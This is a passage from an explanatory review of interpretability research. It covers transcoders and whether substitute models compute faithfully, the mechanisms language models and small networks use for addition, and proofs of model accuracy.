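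When A and B coincide on 9% of inputs, the split latents have a description 0.34 bits shorter than that of the two variables A and B. An intervention tests more directly whether the network uses those two variables. A researcher could take an input with both properties, remove A from the activation and see whether the network still responds to B as it does on the rare inputs where B occurs alone. If it does, and the same holds with A and B reversed, the network uses two variables, even though their description is longer.

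## When a substitute model uses a lookup table and the original does not

An SAE describes the activations in one layer, but not the computation that turns them into the activations of the next. To study that computation, researchers often train a simpler substitute model to imitate a layer and then analyse the substitute. But the substitute may produce the right outputs by different steps.

### Imitating a layer

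The usual substitute is a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed as a variant of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder reads the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each latent reads along one vector, e, and writes along another, d. Training minimises the error in predicting the layer's output, plus the same sparsity penalty as for an SAE.

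Transcoders make it easier to trace how latents affect each other. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. An active latent i in one layer therefore directly adds

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to what latent j receives at the same position in a later layer. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed by the weights, so it describes the connection on every input. With SAEs before and after an MLP layer, the effect of one latent on another passes through thousands of neurons, and researchers have to recalculate it for each input. If a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one text, for example, that calculation doesn't tell them whether English surnames would do the same.

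Transcoders don't seem to be harder to interpret than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

### The right output by the wrong steps

In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE that accurately rebuilds activations from latents with single meanings validly describes what the activations contain, even if the description is awkward for understanding the computation. A transcoder also implies a claim about how the layer produces its output, and this claim can be false. A transcoder can match a layer on all its training data through a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms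 return the same sorted list. The transcoder and the layer may then give different outputs for new inputs.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a substitute model reaches its output by the same steps as the original. One way to measure it is to make the same small change in both models and compare the effects.

Training a separate transcoder for each layer limits how far the substitute model's steps can differ from the network's, because each transcoder has to match the network's activations after a single layer. Two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But Olah's example shows that the mechanism can differ even within one layer.

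### A latent for one repeated input

The layer in the example takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the neurons output 0 and 0.4. The training data consists of lists of numbers, each either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned the original neurons almost exactly.

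Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a latent that added

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output. This latent detects p and outputs p, so it is a datapoint feature. The latents for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer activated on p. If the layer had memorised p, as the toy network of Henighan and colleagues memorised its training examples, such a latent would be faithful. But this layer treats p like any other input.

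Datapoint features of this kind need both repetition and a sparsity penalty. A special latent for p helps the transcoder little if p isn't repeated, and using one latent instead of three has no benefit without the penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

We can build a simplified version by hand for lists without negative numbers. One latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes (1, 1, 1). The ordinary latent for the first number becomes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the latents for the next two numbers change in the same way. The results for the first three numbers are:

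| Input | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.24, 0.24, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

If most numbers are zero, inputs like (0.6, 0.6, 0) are rare, so the average error stays small. The penalty on p also falls, because only one latent is active.

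To detect datapoint features automatically, Olah looked at what each latent adds to the output on p. A latent's score is the length of this contribution along the direction of p minus the largest of the contribution's first three entries, or zero if the result is negative. The special latent above contributes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary latent that contributes (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. The transcoder's total memorisation is the sum of these scores. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only because the repeated input is known in advance.

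### What the Jacobian exposes

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, while the hand-built transcoder makes every output depend on all three inputs:

| | Effect on output 1 | Effect on output 2 | Effect on output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing input 1, true layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
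| Changing input 1, transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 therefore lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs, even though its output on p itself is perfect.

Comparing weights directly would be less informative, because different weights can implement the same mechanism. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves both the layer's output and its Jacobian unchanged. The Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. Over many inputs, the Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together.

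Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the hand-built example, the sum of squared differences between the two Jacobians' entries is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Comparing complete Jacobians takes too much computation in large layers, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference between the results in the example is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, so the average is again 6.

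With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the latents for the first three numbers still differed slightly from the original neurons. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism, by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. Such latents are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian.

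An exact match to the original network's Jacobian may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian includes small effects from those other things. Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore these effects. He presents the experiment as preliminary.

The worst-case test that Bushnaq and colleagues use in parameter decomposition would also reject this datapoint feature. When the input is p, a part for p would output (1, 1, 1) by itself, but also switching on the ordinary parts for each number would make the output (2, 2, 2).

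### The same test on language models

Comparisons of Jacobians suggest that transcoders for language models are also unfaithful to some extent. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested transcoders on an 18-layer language model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, and the match between the transcoders' Jacobians and those of the original layers seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. One cause is the design itself, since a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the layer it replaces may respond to many more.

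Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing each latent with a linear map that is active on only some inputs and can read from and write to many directions at once. These maps matched the original model's Jacobians substantially better at the same L0, though some were hard to interpret.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents that closely matched single neurons. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05, and they varied more between training runs.

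A similarity of 0.3 is weaker evidence against the substitute model than it seems. In late layers, keeping only the most active of the original model's own neurons gave a similarity about as high or higher. Those neurons belong to the original mechanism, so a low score may partly reflect how many neurons were left out. But Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give little support for treating the other latents as variables that the model uses.

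Transcoders do better in a language model whose units are sparse by design. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer and only eight active at a time. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE with the same numbers of total and active latents on one layer. On average, a neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest vector in the transcoder and 0.465 with the closest in the SAE. So modelling the computation helped to recover the network's units, but even a transcoder with an error of only 1% did not recover them exactly.

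### Transcoders that write to several layers

Separate transcoders for each layer often find long chains of similar latents, each activating the next. To shorten them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for instance, is

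ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

where z₁ lists the latents that read at layer 1 and D₁₃ contains the vectors they write to layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. The average path from input to prediction had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced it with latents in layer 1.

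In the per-layer version, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforced each other. The cross-layer version showed none of this, so if the model works this way, that version's shorter explanation is unfaithful, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested faithfulness directly by making matching changes in the model and in a version of the substitute corrected to reproduce the model's activations on one prompt. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

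The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on a latent's activation multiplied by the length of all its output vectors joined together. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of 4. An early latent that is already active can therefore write to later layers with less added penalty than separate latents would incur, even where the original network computes something new.

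### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is either 1 or −1, so there are sixteen possible cases. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

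g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The final value i is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ, which happens in four of the sixteen cases.

Per-layer transcoders reproduced the two steps, and the latents for the second layer read only e, f, g and h. A cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but it used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these latents each responded to one of the cases where the answer is true, such as (1, −1, 1, −1), and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four responded when one of the pairs matched, and removed the corresponding values.

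The cross-layer transcoder replaced intermediate variables with a lookup table. In the original network, i depends on the input only through e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. The transcoder's explanation does not include this connection.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the same shortcut. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

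Both kinds of transcoder were trained on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer version, the number of active latents was similar across layers, so the imbalance probably didn't come from the activations themselves.

They then used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B to trace what contributed to the model's most likely next word on dozens of prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up fairly evenly through the layers. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers. We would expect this if the cross-layer transcoder skipped intermediate steps, but also if it correctly merged long chains of repeated latents. The per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also came from different teams, so other differences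 in training may have affected the result.

The clearest disagreement concerned the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Some latents in the per-layer transcoders responded to lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that general grammar contributes to this prediction. These latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

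The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The steering results favour the per-layer explanation because they show that the latents' directions can affect the model's grammar, but they don't show that the model normally uses these directions to complete the licence. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be accurate in this case, and that the per-layer transcoders may have added an intermediate step that the original model doesn't use.

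It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the low penalty on extra output vectors. The researchers suggested penalising each layer's vector separately, so that writing to four layers would count four times. One reader of their original forum post had tried this on Qwen 3 models and seen little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers.

### Whether the steps matter if the outputs agree

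Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the XOR network and its cross-layer substitute gave very different outputs. There are none among the sixteen original cases, but there might be some among inputs with values other than 1 and −1. This reader thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new kinds of input.

Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on other data, but argued that this isn't enough. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, yet an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. The reader didn't dispute this use of "faithful", but still cared only about the predictions.

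The XOR example can illustrate both positions. Suppose we replace the second layer's calculation with a sum of four terms that read the inputs directly:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

The one-step version gives the same answer as the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, including the sixteen cases. Outside that range, the two can differ. For (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. The reader's test would therefore expose the shortcut only if it included inputs outside that range.

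An intervention reveals the difference between the two versions on an ordinary input. Both give 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1), but if a researcher sets e to zero before the second layer, the original's answer changes to 0, while i′ stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e. The one-step version is safe for predicting answers for inputs between −1 and 1, but not for editing the network or checking whether it really computes an intermediate result.

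## Addition as a test of the three accounts

Addition is useful for comparing the three accounts of features because each leads to a clear prediction. If a network stores sums, it has a record for each pair of numbers it has seen and can't add other pairs. If it sorts problems into cases, its units respond to groups such as "the first number ends in 6" or "the sum is between 90 and 100". If it computes a variable, some part of its activation encodes the sum a + b, and later layers use that value whichever two numbers produced it.

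### Adding angles

The simplest version is addition modulo a prime p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 wraps around to 11, and there are 3,481 possible pairs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained small transformers on 80% of these pairs. The networks added every pair correctly, including about 700 that were not in the training data, so they can't have relied on a list of stored sums.

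Instead, they place each number on a circle. Let ω = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. The number a becomes the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), and b becomes (cos ωb, sin ωb). A network can then add the numbers by adding their angles:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

Wrapping around takes no extra work, because a full turn leads back to the same point. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

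The last layer scores each possible answer c by

cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc

which is largest when c is correct. With a single frequency, the correct answer's lead can be tiny. If p = 59 and k = 12, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 5 too high scores 0.994, because 12 × 5 = 60 is almost exactly one full turn. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If we add the scores for all four with equal weight, the correct answer gets 4 and the answer that is 5 too high gets only 0.85.

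### How the middle layer multiplies

The angle formulas require the network to multiply cos ωa by cos ωb, but a ReLU layer cannot directly multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues, who described the algorithm in 2023, ran the middle layer on every possible input and found that multiplication explained its outputs well. This showed what the layer computes but not how. Yip and colleagues call such a check a "null interpretation", because it is no shorter than a list of the layer's behaviour on each input.

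One researcher later conjectured that the layer uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A ReLU layer can't square a number exactly, but it can approximate the curve with straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses this method to construct a ReLU network that does modular addition with differences of squares. Eight neurons approximate z² between −1 and 1 to within 1/49. The full construction needs 36p neurons, or 2,124 for p = 59, whereas the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had only 512.

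Those networks turned out to work differently. Their attention always gave the two numbers equal weight, so the middle layer received the average of the two points on the circle. For the cosines, this is

½(cos ωa + cos ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2)

and the sines follow the same pattern. The average therefore points at half the desired angle, and the layer only has to double it. If the first factor is negative, the average points the opposite way, but this doesn't matter, because doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn.

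To double the angle, the layer uses many neurons with different offsets φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, each neuron adds the following to the score of answer c:

ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(ωc + 2φ)

In the main network, the offset on the output side was almost exactly twice the offset on the input side, and the offsets were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. The exact area is

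∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c)

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. It doesn't take many rectangles to get close. If a, b and c are all 0, the exact area is 0.667, while eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785 and sixteen give 0.693. The trained network's average error was 3–5%, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and not all of them fit this pattern. In 100 of them, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among those 100 networks, 78 closely doubled the offsets at all frequencies and 54 had roughly even spacing. The approximation still had an error below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks.

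In this explanation, the intermediate variables are the sines and cosines. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle, and nobody could work out its role from the inputs that activate it.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named two designs. A "clock" network adds the angles directly, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. A "pizza" network averages the points and then doubles the angle, as in the networks above. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the averaging step is linear, whereas adding angles is not.

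A pizza network scores each answer by

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos ω(a + b − c)

so its confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 average to the centre of the face, and so do 12 and 6, although the sums are 12 and 6. A network with only this frequency couldn't distinguish the two problems. Other frequencies have their blind spots in different places, which is another reason to use several.

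Networks switched sharply between the two designs as their width and attention strength varied. Many ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

The two designs can be hard to tell apart. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the formulas for either design explained 81% of the variance in artificial data from the other. A more reliable test is to measure what share of the total variation in the correct answer's score remains among pairs with the same difference, a − b. A high share means the difference hardly matters, as in a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in the 2026 study, trained with several learning rules, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990.

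But a network's outputs can fit the clock formula even when it averages the two points internally. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the final scores and the pizza formula only 86%. This happened because most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. That wave favours the correct answer most strongly where the pizza score is close to zero, so it compensates for the weak score there.

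### A description that fits both designs

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 90 is fully determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If a sum in that range leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number in both classes.

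A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, but waves produce approximate classes. At frequency 12, the sums 20, 25 and 30 form a chain on the circle, each about 6 degrees from the next, while 20 and 21 are 73 degrees apart. A neuron with this frequency therefore responds similarly to 20, 25 and 30. McCracken and colleagues call such a chain an "approximate coset". Neurons with other frequencies respond to other chains, and the correct answer is where the active chains overlap.

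They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and plain MLP networks, with up to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of p = 59, five random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. Most of the networks Yip and colleagues trained used three to five frequencies.

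This account explains the network in terms of classes of inputs, but each class is a stretch of a circle, and the position on that circle is a variable. By design, it leaves out how the network gets from a and b to the position of the sum. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. The account shows what clocks and pizzas have in common, but someone who wants to edit the middle layer still needs the more detailed explanation.

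### Last digits and rough magnitudes

Language models learn addition alongside many other tasks, so there is less reason to expect one simple algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths. In one, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated latents for sums ending in 5. In others, latents for the rough size of the two numbers activated latents for a sum of about 92. Together, these paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

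To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of groups of latents. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the low-precision latents disrupted the magnitude path but not the last digit.

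The last-digit latents come closest to stored sums in this circuit. But there are only 100 pairs of last digits, and each pair covers 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. So a latent for "6 plus 9" stores an answer in single-digit addition but represents a class of inputs in two-digit addition. Almost no latents represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why some intermediate step is unavoidable. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's total is an amount that depends on a plus an amount that depends on b. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is active on both of the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, whose answers are 4 and 6. So no latent can detect a sum of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers.

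They attribute this limit to the architecture of the model as well as the transcoder. That doesn't show that the model's own intermediate step is a table of digits, because cross-layer transcoders can replace computed variables with lookup tables. The evidence for the two paths is also mostly qualitative, and the largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

### A bag of heuristics

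Similar cases appear in individual neurons, without a transcoder. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with up to 70 billion parameters on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts to find the components that mattered for arithmetic. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B.

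The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, which they call heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. That leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 would narrow them down to 158, 168 and 178, and a few more neurons could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

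They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems that the heuristic covered, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. In another test, they used only a problem's numbers and answer to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

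The classification is fairly loose, since a neuron counts as a heuristic if the problems that activate it most overlap with a pattern by 60%, and the researchers chose the patterns by looking at plots of activations. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The list of cases that apply to a problem therefore doesn't predict whether the model will solve it.

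*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) followed up with three smaller Llama models and found that a compact set of these neurons was shared by symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, the neurons are in layers where the answer is already readable, so the copied activations may carry the finished answer.

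### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three models, including GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and approximated the activation for a number a with nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T gives one circle. The circle for T = 10 records the last digit, and the one for T = 2 records whether the number is even. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spring, so the full shape, with several circles and one line, is called a generalised helix.

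To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model with a wrong number in place of a, then replaced that number's activation with the helix approximation of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer. For comparison, it also shows the results of substituting the complete activation and an approximation by principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

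| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplication and division, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in some other way.

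Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm, in which attention moves the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. But they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The same step remained unexplained in the small networks until 2024.

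### One sum for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap by studying how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it.

The evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn the relevant directions, then copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, copying from a question about months into an addition prompt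 produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month.

This is stronger evidence for a variable than a swap between two addition problems, where the copied part might just be the final answer. The final answer to the question about August is "February", but copying the activation led to the answer 14. The activation also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Neither a list of answers nor a class for each month would predict this.

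Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group produces the angle of the sum on its own circle. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two readings of the activation, so the model may not need the rectangles that the small ReLU networks used.

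The circles may not contain everything the model uses. To change a sum by editing the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the edit ten times as large as the original signal. They also studied only one model and can't yet explain how it converts 14 to February.

### Larger and newer models

The helix does not carry over to every model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which can read sums as text or from an image. The paper found 22 directions in a late layer that largely controlled the answer. Swapping the activation along these directions gave the complete predicted number in 69–86% of cases. But the 11 directions that best matched waves accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

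Gemma seemed to have a variable for the whole number. It writes numbers one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions had almost no effect on the digit it was about to write. When Juan and colleagues swapped only these 13 between two numbers with the same first digit, the model kept that digit and then wrote the other number's second digit in 77.6% of cases. Gemma used different directions for the same number in text and in images. Swapping along the directions learned for one format recovered 53% of the effect in the other, and 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes to match. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports a similar result for digits in three-digit sums, where directions learned in one context worked in another only after rotation.

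Differences in how models split numbers into tokens may explain some of the variety. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch on addition developed circles when an answer took several tokens, because each token is then a sum that wraps around at 1,000. When the answer was a single token, whether circles appeared depended on the training algorithm.

### Do the accounts conflict?

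The heuristics and the helix conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron takes the last-digit circle as input and computes ReLU(cos(2π(n − 5)/10)), where n is the sum. It is active when n ends in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. If we subtract 0.81 before applying the ReLU, it is active only when n ends in 5. A plot of its activations shows a heuristic for last digits, but its input is a wave, so both descriptions are correct.

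The neurons in Llama show how the two levels fit together. One neuron with period 5 responds when the hour in a question is a multiple of 5 and the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This is a narrow case, but the outputs of all the neurons with this period add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo 5, and later layers receive that vector. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in these models as parallel computations that are ambiguous separately but together point to one answer.

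So cases describe individual neurons and latents well, while variables better describe what passes from one stage to the next. Where the two descriptions make different predictions, the swaps between months and sums favour the variable, because a set of cases for adding numbers wouldn't by itself imply that months use the same sum. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that some important latents, such as those for sums starting with 9, have no simple description in terms of waves.

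There is little sign that these models store complete two-digit sums. Stored answers seem more plausible for pairs of single digits. When OLMo-2 lost arithmetic ability in Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, the edit could have removed either memorised sums or a specialised mechanism. The small size of Llama's mechanism, 28 neurons, makes the second explanation more credible, although Llama and OLMo-2 are different models.

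### The problem of carrying

The accounts still differ on carrying. When people add 46 and 57 on paper, they add 6 and 7, write 3 and carry 1. A network that worked this way would have a variable for the carry, equal to 0 or 1. A network that instead combined the last digit with a rough magnitude would have no such variable, and it would be least reliable where a small error in the magnitude changes the tens digit.

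Errors on long sums look more like the rough version. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models from 2025 and found two common kinds of mistake. Models lined up the digits wrongly, or they carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these made up 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% of those of GPT-5. There is no obvious reason why a stored table of digit sums would fail at 9 and 10 in particular. Errors on different borderline columns were also largely independent, so they accumulate with length. A model that gets each borderline column wrong 2% of the time has a 67% chance of getting 20 of them right.

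*The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that activations cluster around the ten possible digits, that the carry from the previous column subdivides each cluster, and that errors are frequent in the zones between clusters. This fits a continuous quantity that sometimes ends up on the wrong side of a boundary. The model could still use a separate variable for the carry, because the subdivisions show that the activations contain that information. If it does, changing that variable from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit by one, whatever the other digits are. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for causally valid interventions on carries and found none, but notes that the same methods might succeed in other settings.

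## What each description can prove about a network

For addition, cases and waves could both describe the same neuron, and researchers had to intervene on the network to find out what later layers used. Another way to compare descriptions is by what they let someone prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of a small network into guaranteed lower bounds on its accuracy.

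Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program carries out. The time researchers spend finding the explanation doesn't count towards this length.

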